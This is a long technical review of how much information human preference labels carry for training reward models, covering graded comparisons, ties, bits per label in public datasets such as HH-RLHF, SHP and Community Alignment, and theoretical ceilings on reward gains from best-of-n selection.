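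On RM-Bench, a harder test, a model trained on HelpSteer2's preferences scored 77.3. One trained on the three English parts of HelpSteer3 scored 79.9, and one trained only on the multilingual part scored 82.4. Training on all four parts gave 78.5, lower than either subset alone. Long answers affected the English model's scores much more than the multilingual model's, and mixing the data seems to have combined conflicting standards. Models that wrote a critique before scoring did better when trained on the mixture, reaching 82.7. They learned to write critiques through reinforcement learning instead of copying human reasons, and they need more than 100 times as much computation to judge an answer.

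### What the grade adds to the direction

A choice among seven options can carry log₂(7) = 2.81 bits, compared with 1 bit for two options. One of the seven options in HelpSteer2 is "neither is valid", so an answer that names a winner can carry at most log₂(6) = 2.58 bits, of which 1 is for the direction and 1.58 for the strength.

The averages and spread that Wang and colleagues give for HelpSteer2 imply that, among pairs with a winner, about 43% were labeled "slightly better", 36% "better" and 21% "much better". The strength of preference therefore has an entropy of 1.53 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58 bits for three labels.

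Most of this is probably noise. Weighted kappa behaves much like a correlation, so the original 0.489 can be used as the reliability of one annotator's graded preference, if differences in taste count as noise. By the formula for ratings, a preference with that reliability carries 0.48 bits, of which about 0.27 come from its direction alone. The strength of the preference therefore adds roughly 0.2 bits, or slightly less because six grades are coarser than the formula assumes.

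The strength of a preference can also show which judgments to trust. Suppose half of an annotator's answers are "slightly better" and 65% of those are right, while the other half are "much better" and 95% of those are right. Knowing the strength then raises the information about which response is better from 0.28 to 0.39 bits per answer. Wang and colleagues suggest this as a side benefit of the weighted version, since errors should be more common among slight preferences.

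Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *When Less Is More*, reached a conclusion that appears to contradict this. They proved that reducing graded comparisons to their direction can give a more accurate ranking. In their model, the probability of a graded answer k (from −3 to 3 without 0, if there are three strengths) is

P(k) ∝ exp(φ(sign(k) × γ) + ψ(k))

where γ is the difference in quality between the two items, φ is an increasing function with φ(−x) = −φ(x), and ψ sets how common each strength is. The quality difference affects only the sign of the answer. Dividing P(k) by P(−k) gives exp(2φ(γ)) for every k, so "much better" points the wrong way exactly as often as "slightly better". Once the direction is known, the strength contains no further information about the items.

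The proof assumes no ties and covers only one estimator, the counting algorithm, which adds up the results of each item's comparisons and ranks the items by their totals. If the algorithm adds up grades, a "much better" counts three times as much as a "slightly better" for no good reason, and the totals become noisier. Suppose A beats B in 60% of comparisons and the three strengths are equally common. Adding up grades then takes about 17% more comparisons than counting wins to reach the same accuracy.

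This doesn't violate the data processing inequality. Removing the strengths adds no information, and in this model it loses none. It only keeps irrelevant variation out of the totals. An estimator based on the model's own probabilities would produce the same ranking with or without the strengths.

The result applies to a dataset only if strong preferences are no more reliable than weak ones. Xu and colleagues motivate their model with basketball scores, film ratings and GPT-4's grades for AI answers, where large differences are rarer than small ones. But large differences could also be rare if preference strength depended on the gap in quality. It appears to in HelpSteer2, where 93% of the strong preferences went with a gap of three or four points in helpfulness, while slight preferences most often went with a gap of one.

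If annotators perceive the gap between two answers with normally distributed noise and grade it consistently, a graded comparison of closely matched answers can carry about one and a half times as much information as an ungraded one. The direction of the preference alone keeps 64% of the Fisher information in what the annotator perceived, while six well-placed grades keep up to 94%. Real annotators' grades are likely to carry less than this, because annotators may draw the line between "slightly better" and "better" in different places.

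### Ties

How much a tie reveals depends on what is being estimated. In the robot experiments of Bıyık and colleagues, simulated users could answer "about equal" when two movements seemed equally good. The robot used the answers to estimate how much the user valued each feature of a movement. A tie helps with this because it makes a large difference in value between the two movements much less likely. With the settings in those simulations, a user says "about equal" 46% of the time if the movements have the same value, 22% if their values differ by 2, and 4% if they differ by 4.

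The option also reduced wrong answers, so Bıyık and colleagues separated the two effects by comparing a robot that learned from the ties with one that discarded them. Learning from the ties helped in three of four simulated tasks and made little difference in the fourth. The simulated users followed the same model of ties that the robot assumed. The study with real people did not offer the option.

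In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) considers a different task, in which people compare answers from two language models to establish which model they prefer overall. Lee discards ties and argues that counting them can only lower the information per judgment. A tie favours neither model, so it doesn't help decide which one is ahead. On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors make such comparisons, the median tie rate was 11% across frequently compared pairs of models and 21% across the closely matched ones.

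Lee's claim holds for the average but not for the total. If t is the share of ties, the information per judgment divides into two parts:

information in all answers = information in whether there is a tie + (1 − t) × information in a decisive answer

The first part cannot be negative, so keeping the ties never reduces the total. The first part is zero if ties are equally common whether or not one model is ahead. In that case, discarding ties raises the average only because the same total is divided by fewer judgments, even though people spent time on the ties too.

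Suppose 1,000 judgments produce 480 wins for one model, 320 for the other and 200 ties. Without the ties, the lead of 160 is 5.7 standard errors from an even result. Counting each tie as half a vote for each model changes neither the lead nor its random variation, so the lead is still 5.7 standard errors from an even result. Lee reports that half votes raise the number of judgments needed in a fairly close contest from 186 to 300, but this increase matches a formula for yes/no answers, which overstates the random variation when some answers are half votes.

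A reward model is more like the robot than like Lee's test, because it has to learn how far apart answers are. The 22% of HelpSteer2 pairs that averaged out to zero may contain such information, but Wang and colleagues left them out of training because they regarded them as low-confidence preferences that might add noise.

### When ratings and comparisons disagree

An earlier study, *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), found much less agreement between ratings and preferences than HelpSteer2 did. It collected 1-to-7 ratings of answers and, independently, had people choose the better of two answers or call them equal. The comparisons derived from the ratings differed from the direct comparisons for about 60% of pairs.

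| Result for 500 pairs | Share |
|---|---|
| Ratings and comparison agree | 40.6% |
| One gives a tie and the other a winner | 45.0% |
| They give opposite winners | 14.2% |

Most of the disagreements are pairs that tied under one method but not the other, and ratings produced more ties (41% of pairs) than comparisons did (31%). When both methods produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time. Overall, agreement is only a little above the 33% expected by chance with these proportions of ties and wins. The mutual information between the two sets of results is about 0.03 bits per pair.

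Several differences between the studies could explain why HelpSteer2 looks much more consistent. Its annotators rated and compared the answers in one sitting, and Wang and colleagues removed outliers before measuring how well the ratings matched the preferences. In the earlier study, all the answers came from one small language model, Alpaca-7B, so many pairs were probably close in quality. Bansal and colleagues found that the pairs with conflicting results were closer than the rest. People may also apply different standards in the two formats. In one example, annotators who compared two answers chose the denser one and found the other dull, but in the ratings the denser one was marked down for ignoring instructions. In the 2026 study of Chinese paintings, the same experts scored and compared the works, and they also agreed with each other less on converted scores than on direct comparisons.

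The format of the final test also affected which reward model seemed better, and the one trained on comparisons had an advantage only when the test used comparisons too. Bansal and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo rate and compare answers, trained a reward model on each set of judgments, and used each one to select the best of 64 answers to new prompts. People then judged the selected answers against those of an older OpenAI model. When they compared answers directly, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the win rate from 34% to 45%, and the one trained on ratings raised it to 39%. When they rated the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on comparisons and 5.0 for the one trained on ratings, a difference well within sampling error for 553 prompts.

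## Bits per label in public preference datasets

Most public preference datasets give two answers to each prompt and a label that names the better one. Each label carries at most one bit, so 100,000 labels hold at most 12.5 kilobytes. How much less than one bit a real label carries depends on how predictable people's choices are. Researchers can estimate that predictability from how often two people give the same label, or from how well a trained model predicts the labels.

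### From agreement to bits

The contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT agreed about 73% of the time. If the two answers appear in random order, each label on its own is equally likely to favor the first or the second, and two people's labels share 1 − h(0.73) = 0.16 bits. As with films that viewers rated twice, one label conveys at least this much about the preference behind both, because both labels contain noise.

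Estimating the information in a single label takes a further assumption. Suppose every pair has one right answer, and each person independently finds it with probability p. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

The solution is p = 0.839, and a label with that accuracy carries 0.36 bits.

This calculation treats all pairs as equally hard, but some are harder than others. In CoVal, a dataset that OpenAI published on Hugging Face, people ranked four answers to each contentious question. Fourteen people ranked answers about whether to stop eating beef. Answer A weighed the arguments and left the decision to the individual, while D told everyone to stop. Thirteen of the 14 preferred A to D, so two of the 14 chosen at random would agree on that pair 86% of the time. Answer B also left the decision to the individual. Seven people preferred A to B, six preferred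 B, and one ranked them equally. Two people chosen at random from the 13 with a preference would agree only 46% of the time.

Labels on a mixture of clear and unclear pairs carry more information than their average accuracy suggests. In the extreme case, everyone agrees on 46% of the pairs and chooses at random on the rest, which also gives 73% agreement (46% plus half of 54%). The labels then carry an average of 0.46 bits. Any other mixture with 73% agreement falls between 0.36 and 0.46 bits, as long as people judge independently. By the same reasoning, even a perfect reward model would predict only between 73% and 84% of individual labels.

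If annotators share a habit, such as favouring longer answers, their judgments are not fully independent. They agree more often, but their labels carry less information about quality than the agreement suggests.

### Differences in taste

Part of the remaining half bit or more reflects real differences in what people prefer. Suppose 84% of people prefer A to B, the other 16% prefer B, and each person would give the same label if asked again. Two people would again agree about 73% of the time. Each label would carry 0.36 bits about which answer most people prefer and 0.64 bits about whether the labeler sides with the majority. A company needs those 0.64 bits to adapt answers to individual users, but has little use for them if it trains one model for everybody.

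Some disagreement comes from stable differences between people. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) studied a dataset that records who gave each label. Most annotators preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% leaned towards paragraphs. The researchers adjusted a prediction model to each annotator's taste for lists or paragraphs, using up to 16 of that person's conversations. This slightly improved the model's predictions of the same person's other choices, which could not have happened if the disagreement were random.

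As with ratings of foods, separating taste from noise requires either the same person judging a pair twice or enough labels from each person to reveal a pattern.

### Usable information

The second method measures how well a model can predict the labels. Usable information is the number of bits about a label Y that a given class of models, V, can extract from the input X:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

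The first term is the lowest average log loss that a model in the class can reach without seeing any input, which is 1 bit when the answers appear in random order. The second is the lowest average log loss that a model in the class can reach when it reads the prompt and both answers. Log loss is −log₂(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the label a person chose. In practice, researchers train a model on part of the data and measure its loss on the rest.

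Suppose a model always gives one of the two answers an 80% chance of being chosen. It gains 0.68 bits over a coin toss when the annotator chose that answer and loses 1.32 bits when the annotator chose the other. If the model is right 80% of the time, it gains 0.28 bits on average, which equals 1 − h(0.8). If it is right only 70% of the time, overconfidence cuts the average gain to 0.08 bits, whereas giving the same answers a 70% chance would yield 0.12.

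If V contained every possible function, usable information would equal the mutual information between the text and the label, estimated from labeler agreement at between 0.36 and 0.46 bits for InstructGPT. Real models extract less. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proved that the Bradley–Terry loss is a constant plus a KL divergence. The constant comes from the unpredictability of people's choices, and training can't reduce it. The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the proportions in which people choose each answer.

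Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta used this measure in 2022 to assess how difficult datasets are. They found that about 50 potentially offensive words contained most of the usable information in a well-known hate speech dataset, so a model could do well on it by relying mostly on those words. The same work produced the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP).

SHP contains 385,563 pairs of comments from 18 Reddit forums. Its labels are inferred from votes rather than from direct comparisons, according to Stanford's description. If the later comment in a pair has the higher score, it is presumably the better one, because the earlier comment had more time to collect votes. Each label combines the votes of many people, who could see the current score and may have voted with the majority because of it.

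In *Data Checklist*, Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) measured the usable information in SHP with T5-base, a small language model, and found 0.117 bits per label. The difference in length between the two comments alone carried 0.066 bits, more than half that amount. The text added another 0.069 bits when the model was also given the length difference. The total, 0.135 bits, is higher than the 0.117 bits from the text alone, even though the text determines the length. This is probably because T5 can use the length more easily when it receives the number than when it has to count the words.

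HH-RLHF is an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chatted with a language model and chose between two replies. The same test on its helpfulness part gave 0.037 bits for length and 0.079 bits for the rest.

UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rather than people scored the answers, had only 0.025 bits of usable information per label. T5 may account for much of the shortfall. When *Data Checklist* trained a larger model, Mistral-7B, on UltraFeedback, the model ordered 72% of pairs correctly, which corresponds to at least 0.15 bits per label. A larger model also raises the figure for SHP. The best of Stanford's own models, with 3 billion parameters, predicts 72.8% of SHP's labels correctly, or at least 0.16 bits per label. The 0.15 and 0.16 figures are lower limits because accuracy ignores the model's confidence, which can show which predictions to trust.

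### More labels and wrong labels

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, tested how much the number and accuracy of labels matter. They trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four datasets, and swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of the training pairs. The models' accuracy held up well until 30% to 40% of the labels were swapped. With 30% swapped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy.

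The information in the labels falls much more than that. Labels that were right 84% of the time are right only 64% of the time after such swaps, and each carries 0.05 bits instead of 0.36. The model's accuracy falls less because random swaps bring the split between the two answers closer to even without changing which one most labels favour. Shen and colleagues found that the predicted probabilities moved towards 50% as they swapped more labels. This shift affects log loss but barely changes accuracy, which depends only on which answer the model puts first.

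Their results on dataset size fit this explanation. Cutting the information by 85% is roughly like shrinking the dataset to a seventh of its size, or halving it nearly three times. On the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, each doubling of the data raised accuracy by an average of 2.4 to 4.7 points, so three halvings would lower it by about 7 to 14 points. The swaps reduced the models' accuracy by a similar amount, between 6% and 15% of their best accuracy.

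More training data often did not improve results on RewardBench, whose questions differ from those in the training data. Training on 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF gave better results there than training on 140,000 from HH-RLHF. The number of bits in a set of labels does not show whether the labels concern the preferences that a test measures.

### Answers that do not differ

A label can only provide information about features on which the two answers differ. Suppose the chance that the first answer wins is σ(Σ wⱼdⱼ), where dⱼ is the difference between the answers on feature j and wⱼ is how much people value that feature. If p is this chance, the Fisher information about wⱼ is

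p(1 − p) × dⱼ²

If both answers are equally polite, the label contains no information about how much people value politeness, however carefully they choose.

Movva and colleagues call the features that vary within pairs a dataset's measurable preferences, and those that predict the labels its expressed preferences. Measurable preferences depend on how the answers were generated. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets on people's values, received the same instruction to talk about something important to them. PRISM's answers came independently from 21 language models and differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote several answers at once under instructions to represent diverse values. Those answers differ more in content, such as whether they recommend something luxurious or cheap.

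*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of the answers. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that people within each country varied widely in whether they preferred answers with secular or traditional values. The 21 language models they tested leaned heavily towards secular values in English. When they drew four answers independently from one model, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average. Asking the model for four diverse answers at once raised this to 60%.

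They then built three datasets from PRISM's prompts and had GPT-4o choose the answer that best reflected a given value. The datasets differed only in the answers GPT-4o could choose from. The table shows how often a small Llama model trained to favour traditional values beat its original version on those values, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Source of the answers | Win rate after training |
|---|---|
| One model, independent answers | 49% |
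| 21 models, independent answers | 56% |
| One model, four diverse answers at once | 81% |

When the answers came independently from one model, the trained model learned nothing about traditional values from the labels. The result was 50%, which means no change. Using answers from 21 models helped only slightly because the models tended to give similar answers.

Shen and colleagues found a much weaker effect when they trained models only on pairs with less similar answers. They measured similarity with text embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. The smallest model often improved, but models with a billion parameters or more did about as well when trained on a random sample of the same size. Two answers can differ greatly overall and still agree on the feature that matters, so a general measure of similarity is a poor predictor of how much a model can learn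 from a label.

Pukdee and colleagues propose a more specific measure called connectivity. For any two scoring rules that a reward model might learn, it compares how much they differ on the training pairs with how much they differ on the test answers. Connectivity is low if two rules are nearly indistinguishable on the training pairs but disagree on the test answers, because the labels then cannot be used to tell which rule is right.

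Simple reward models trained on 10,000 pairs from one of four datasets differed in accuracy when tested on questions from UltraFeedback, although each training set could carry at most 10,000 bits. Accuracy was 74% for HH-RLHF, 75% for PKU-SafeRLHF, 78% for SHP and 82% for UltraFeedback itself. SHP had the highest connectivity to the test, more than four times that of HH-RLHF. UltraFeedback did better still because its reward model gave answers more widely separated scores, so small errors were less likely to reverse the order of two answers.

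### What people's choices reward

Movva and colleagues examined what labels convey in seven datasets: HH-RLHF, PRISM, Community Alignment, PKU-SafeRLHF, Reddit pairs from a later version of SHP, votes from Chatbot Arena, and the Tulu 3 collection. They excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems. For each pair, they subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to represent this difference with 32 features, only about four of which were active for a typical pair.

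Movva and colleagues used a language model to describe each feature in words, such as "uses emojis", based on pairs where the feature was strong. They kept a description only if it matched the feature on new pairs. They then tested whether each feature predicted people's choices after controlling for length.

The predictions were scored by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfectly separating pairs where the first answer won from pairs where the second won. The sparse features averaged 0.672 over five datasets, and a trained reward model averaged 0.766. The table also converts these figures to bits, on the assumption that the model's scores follow normal distributions.

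| Dataset | AUC, sparse features | AUC, reward model | Bits, sparse features | Bits, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 0.11 | 0.27 |

Movva and colleagues calculate that the features achieve 67% of the reward model's improvement over chance. In bits, the share is closer to 40%, because information grows faster than AUC. The features explain nearly everything the reward model learned from Chatbot Arena but very little of what it learned from HH-RLHF. The Reddit figures are high partly because Movva and colleagues kept only pairs in which the preferred comment had at least twice as many upvotes. PRISM's figures come from comparing the best and worst answers in each set.

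The features correspond at least roughly to people's reasons. In Community Alignment, where many annotators explained their choices, at least one of the four active features matched the explanation 60% of the time, compared with 33% for four inactive features chosen at random.

People's preferences often conflict across datasets. Jokes and an informal tone help an answer on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF and PRISM. In HH-RLHF, engaging with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowers an answer's win rate by 14 points. On Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowers it by 31 points.

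Mixing such datasets can destroy information. Suppose people prefer the answer with a joke 65% of the time in one dataset and 35% of the time in another of equal size. A label from either dataset carries 0.07 bits about which answer contains the joke. In the mixture, the joke wins half the time, so a model without information about each pair's source learns nothing about whether people prefer jokes.

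A label can also carry information that a developer does not want a model to learn. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs in which people had most clearly favoured a harmful answer over a refusal. This raised a reward model's accuracy on safety questions from 9% to 46% (chance is 25%) without reducing its accuracy on other questions.

Other labels are ambiguous. In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowers an answer's win rate by 34 points. The topic was often irrelevant, as when someone asked for help with an outfit for a formal event. The annotators probably didn't object to sustainability itself, since 75% placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. But a reward model could learn to score answers lower for mentioning sustainability even when a user asks about it.

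### Four answers per prompt in Community Alignment

Community Alignment, which Meta released in 2025, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each comparison involves four answers, so the maximum number of bits it can carry depends on whether annotators picked the best answer or ranked all four. Zhang, Milli and colleagues write that annotators chose a preferred answer, but they instructed annotators to "rank" the answers.

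The evidence suggests that annotators picked one of the four answers in each turn rather than ranking them all. The median annotator completed 26 conversations and 67 comparisons, or about 2.6 comparisons per conversation, and each conversation had two to four turns. One comparison therefore covers all four answers in a turn, since splitting a ranking into pairs would give six comparisons per turn. The annotators' explanations typically name one preferred answer and do not rank the others.

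A pick from four answers carries at most 2 bits, which gives the dataset a ceiling of 467,000 bits. Full rankings would have raised the ceiling to 1.07 million. Converting each pick into three pairs, each won by the chosen answer, produces 700,000 pairs, but they still contain at most 467,000 bits.

The dataset's design partly compensates for this. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, which shows how opinion is split on a question, and each annotator gave many labels, which helps separate their taste from noise.

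### Estimates for five datasets

The table multiplies the number of labels in each dataset by an estimate of the bits per label. For the first four datasets, the estimate is based on how well a particular reward model could predict the labels, so a better model might give a higher estimate. A pick from four answers counts as 1.5 pairwise comparisons and a ranking of four counts as 3.8, based on the Plackett–Luce model for answers of similar quality.

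No comparable reward model results are available for CoVal, so its estimate assumes that people agree as often as the InstructGPT contractors did. CoVal's 1,012 participants gave 18,384 assessments, each time ranking the answers once by personal preference and once by what would be best for the world. The estimate counts only the personal preference ranking because the two overlap heavily. On the question about beef, eight of the 14 people gave the same order both times.

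All the totals count each label as new information, but the ten-thousandth label that shows a preference for lists adds almost nothing to the first 9,999. SHP's labels also overlap because the same comment can appear in many pairs. A post with 50 comments could supply 1,225 pairs, but the order of 50 comments carries at most 214 bits.

| Dataset | Labels | Ceiling in bits | Discounted estimate in bits | Assumption behind the estimate |
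|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 169,352 comparisons | 169,000 | 34,000 | 0.20 bits each, from an AUC of 0.789 |
| SHP | 385,563 comparisons inferred from votes | 386,000 | 60,000 | 0.16 bits each, from 72.8% accuracy; ignores overlap between pairs |
| UltraFeedback | 64,000 comparisons by GPT-4 | 64,000 | 9,500 | 0.15 bits each, from 72% accuracy |
| Community Alignment (2025) | 233,319 picks from four | 467,000 | 60,000 | 0.26 bits each, from an AUC of 0.769 on English pairs |
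| CoVal (2025) | 36,768 rankings of four, with ties | 229,000 | 26,000 | 1.4 bits per assessment, from 73% agreement; second ranking adds nothing |

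## How much reward 300,000 comparisons can support

The totals for the five datasets measure how much the labels convey about people's preferences, not how much a language model can improve by learning from them. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived a ceiling on that improvement for any number of comparisons, M. The ceiling grows with the square root of the logarithm of M, so doubling a dataset of 300,000 comparisons raises it by less than 3%.

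The ceiling also depends on how far the model may move from its original behaviour. Researchers usually measure that distance by KL divergence, which is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the new model's answers. Suppose a model starts giving only the best 1% of its usual answers. Each of those answers becomes 100 times as likely, so the KL divergence is ln(100) = 4.6 nats, or 6.6 bits.

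### Best-of-n selection

The simplest way to improve a model's answers is best-of-n selection, which does not change the model itself. The model writes n answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

To find the KL divergence, rank all the answers the model might give from worst (0) to best (1). Selection makes an answer at position u more or less likely by a factor of n × uⁿ⁻¹. The average logarithm of this factor over the selected answers is

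KL divergence = ln(n) − (n − 1)/n

For n = 4, this is 0.64 nats, or 0.92 of the 2 bits that a pick from four carries. The other 1.08 bits are about the three discarded answers, because the pick also shows that each was worse than the winner.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is an upper bound. In the paper's counterexample, a model has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. However large n is, selection can at most double the better answer's probability, so the KL divergence never exceeds ln(2) = 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. The formula is nearly exact when the model rarely writes the same answer twice.

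### Reward rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes as the KL divergence grows. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model instead. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels. They then used the proxies for best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

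The gold reward at first rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence. Later it fell, because further optimization favoured answers that the proxy overrated. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × ln(d))

where α and β depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the first curve using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the second curve also fits models trained on preferences without a separate reward model.

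In Gao and colleagues' experiments, proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. More comparisons gave higher gold rewards and a smaller decline, but the team found no clean formula for the effect. Aouad and colleagues set out to find one.

### The ceiling and its proof

Their theory starts from a large stock of possible answers. Each answer has a true reward, drawn independently from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each answer admissible with probability p. Annotators label M pairs of answers, and the choice of pairs cannot depend on the rewards or on the prompt. A learner sees the labels and the admissible answers, then selects an answer. The original model knows nothing about the rewards, so its answers are worth μ on average. The learner's choices may differ from the original model's by a KL divergence of at most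 K nats. Its gain, the average reward above μ, then satisfies

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The proof derives one limit from K and another from M, and the lower of the two applies.

The limit from K rests on a general inequality. If two distributions have a KL divergence of at most K, the average of any quantity f under the new one is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of eᶠ under the old one. Let f be t × (reward − μ), where t is any positive number. The original model chooses blindly, so its rewards follow the bell curve, for which the average of eᶠ is at most exp(t²σ²/2). Therefore

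t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2, or gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every t, and the right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). The first nat allows a gain of 1.41σ, while the tenth adds only 0.23σ, because very good answers are rare when rewards follow a bell curve.

M limits how much the learner can gain because M pairs contain at most 2M different answers, and the labels give no information about any others. An answer outside the labeled pairs is worth μ on average, so the learner can gain only from labeled answers that are admissible, and there are at most 2pM of these on average.

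Now suppose the learner knew the exact rewards of all these answers. It would select the best one, or an unlabeled answer if they were all below average. Call the resulting gain Z. Then exp(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t × (reward − μ)) over the admissible labeled answers, and the average of this total is at most (1 + 2pM) × exp(t²σ²/2). Since the average of tZ cannot exceed the logarithm of the average of exp(tZ),

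gain ≤ ln(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

This is the same expression as before with ln(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so the smallest value is σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

The second limit depends on the number of answers the dataset covers, not on their labels. Noise doesn't change it, because the proof assumes the learner has exact rewards, which no labels could improve on. The limit would therefore also apply to ratings or rankings of the same answers, and the form of judgment can only affect how close a learner comes to it.

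### Nineteen bits of selection

With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the data limit is ln(600,001) = 13.3 nats, or 19.2 bits, and the gain is at most 5.2σ. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the maximum gain by 0.13σ. If only one answer in a thousand is admissible for a prompt, the limits fall to 6.4 nats and 3.6σ.

| Comparisons | Limit in nats, p = 1 | Highest gain, p = 1 | Limit in nats, p = 1/1000 | Highest gain, p = 1/1000 |
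|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 8.7 | 4.2σ | 1.9 | 2.0σ |
| 30,000 | 11.0 | 4.7σ | 4.1 | 2.9σ |
| 300,000 | 13.3 | 5.2σ | 6.4 | 3.6σ |
| 3,000,000 | 15.6 | 5.6σ | 8.7 | 4.2σ |

Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow with ln(pM). A smaller K wastes some of the data, while a larger one cannot raise the limit on reward and risks selecting overrated answers. For 300,000 comparisons and p = 1/1000, this gives a K of 6.4 nats, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,600 answers.

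It takes 19.2 bits to single out one of 600,000 answers. The labels can carry up to 300,000 bits, but most of those describe answers that the learner does not select, like the lower places in the editor's ranking when the newspaper prints only one summary. Other prompts can use some of the remaining bits. At p = 1/1000, a thousand prompts with no answers in common could each use 9.2 bits, for a total of about 9,200, which is still only 3% of the maximum.

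An inequality from Russo and Zou (2015), *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, shows why selection has to be counted separately. They proved that when analysts try many analyses and report the most striking result, the average exaggeration is at most σ√(2I), where I is the mutual information, in nats, between the choice of result and the noise in all the results. For the largest of m independent bell-curve values, I is ln(m), which gives √(2 ln(m)) standard deviations. Putting all 300,000 label bits into this formula would allow a gain of 645σ, but a choice among 600,000 answers can use at most 19.2 of those bits.

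### How close a learner can get

With real labels, about 300,000 comparisons may support much less than 5.2σ. The table assumes that labels are free of noise, all answers are admissible and K is unlimited.

| Use of the comparisons | Answers covered | Bits in the labels, at most | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs with no answer in common | 600,000 | 300,000 | 0.56σ |
| Every pair among 774 answers | 774 | 6,317 | 3.2σ |
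| Knockout tournament | 300,001 | 300,000 | 4.6σ |

Comparing 300,000 separate pairs of answers yields the most information, up to 300,000 bits, but the smallest gain in reward. The learner knows which answer won each pair but not which winner is best, and the better of two random answers is on average only 0.56σ above the mean. Comparing every pair among 774 answers takes about the same number of comparisons and reveals their full order. That order carries only log₂(774!) ≈ 6,317 bits, about 2% as much information, but it identifies the best of the 774 answers.

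Aouad and colleagues use the second design to show that their ceiling is nearly attainable. The design covers √(2M) answers instead of 2M, which halves the logarithm, so for large M the gain it guarantees is smaller than the ceiling by a factor of √2. The tournament does better because each round depends on earlier results. Their theory doesn't cover this because it assumes the pairs are fixed in advance, and they leave adaptive collection to future work.

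Noise also affects the designs differently. Suppose labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and an answer that is better by σ wins 73% of the time. With separate pairs, noise reduces the gain from 0.56σ to about 0.36σ. When every pair among 774 answers is compared, each answer has 773 results, and a top answer's share of wins is enough to estimate its quality to within about 0.16σ. Most of the 3.2σ gain should therefore remain. The proof by Aouad and colleagues shows only that the loss disappears as the dataset grows. Their upper bound on the loss is too loose to be useful here, since it exceeds 30,000σ.

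### Tests with a simulated judge

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a reward model with 70 billion parameters, as the gold judge. They took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena data and had a small Qwen3 model write 600 answers to each. They split each prompt's answers into 300 separate pairs, and the judge labeled each pair. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

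The test used 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For each proxy, Aouad and colleagues tried best-of-n selection with many values of n and recorded the highest average gold reward. They fitted the formula a + b√ln(M) to these highest rewards across ten versions of each proxy, trained on different amounts of data. The formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation for the smallest proxy, and 98.9% and 97.2% for the larger ones.

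Formulas in which the reward grows with √M or with M did much worse, at 80.3% and 57.1% for the smallest proxy. These results clearly rule out steady growth, but they are much weaker evidence for √ln(M), because a formula with ln(M) fitted the smallest proxy almost as well, at 99.0%. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √ln(M) plotted against ln(M) is nearly a straight line, deviating by at most about 4% of its total rise. Statistical tests favoured √ln(M) for the two larger proxies when the labels had no noise, but could not distinguish between the formulas for the smallest.

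The noisy labels disagreed with the judge's scores 33.6% of the time, so each carried perhaps 0.08 bits. With these labels, the fit was between 94.7% and 96.3%, though plain ln(M) did slightly better for the smallest proxy. Aouad and colleagues suggest that averaging out the noise may take more data.

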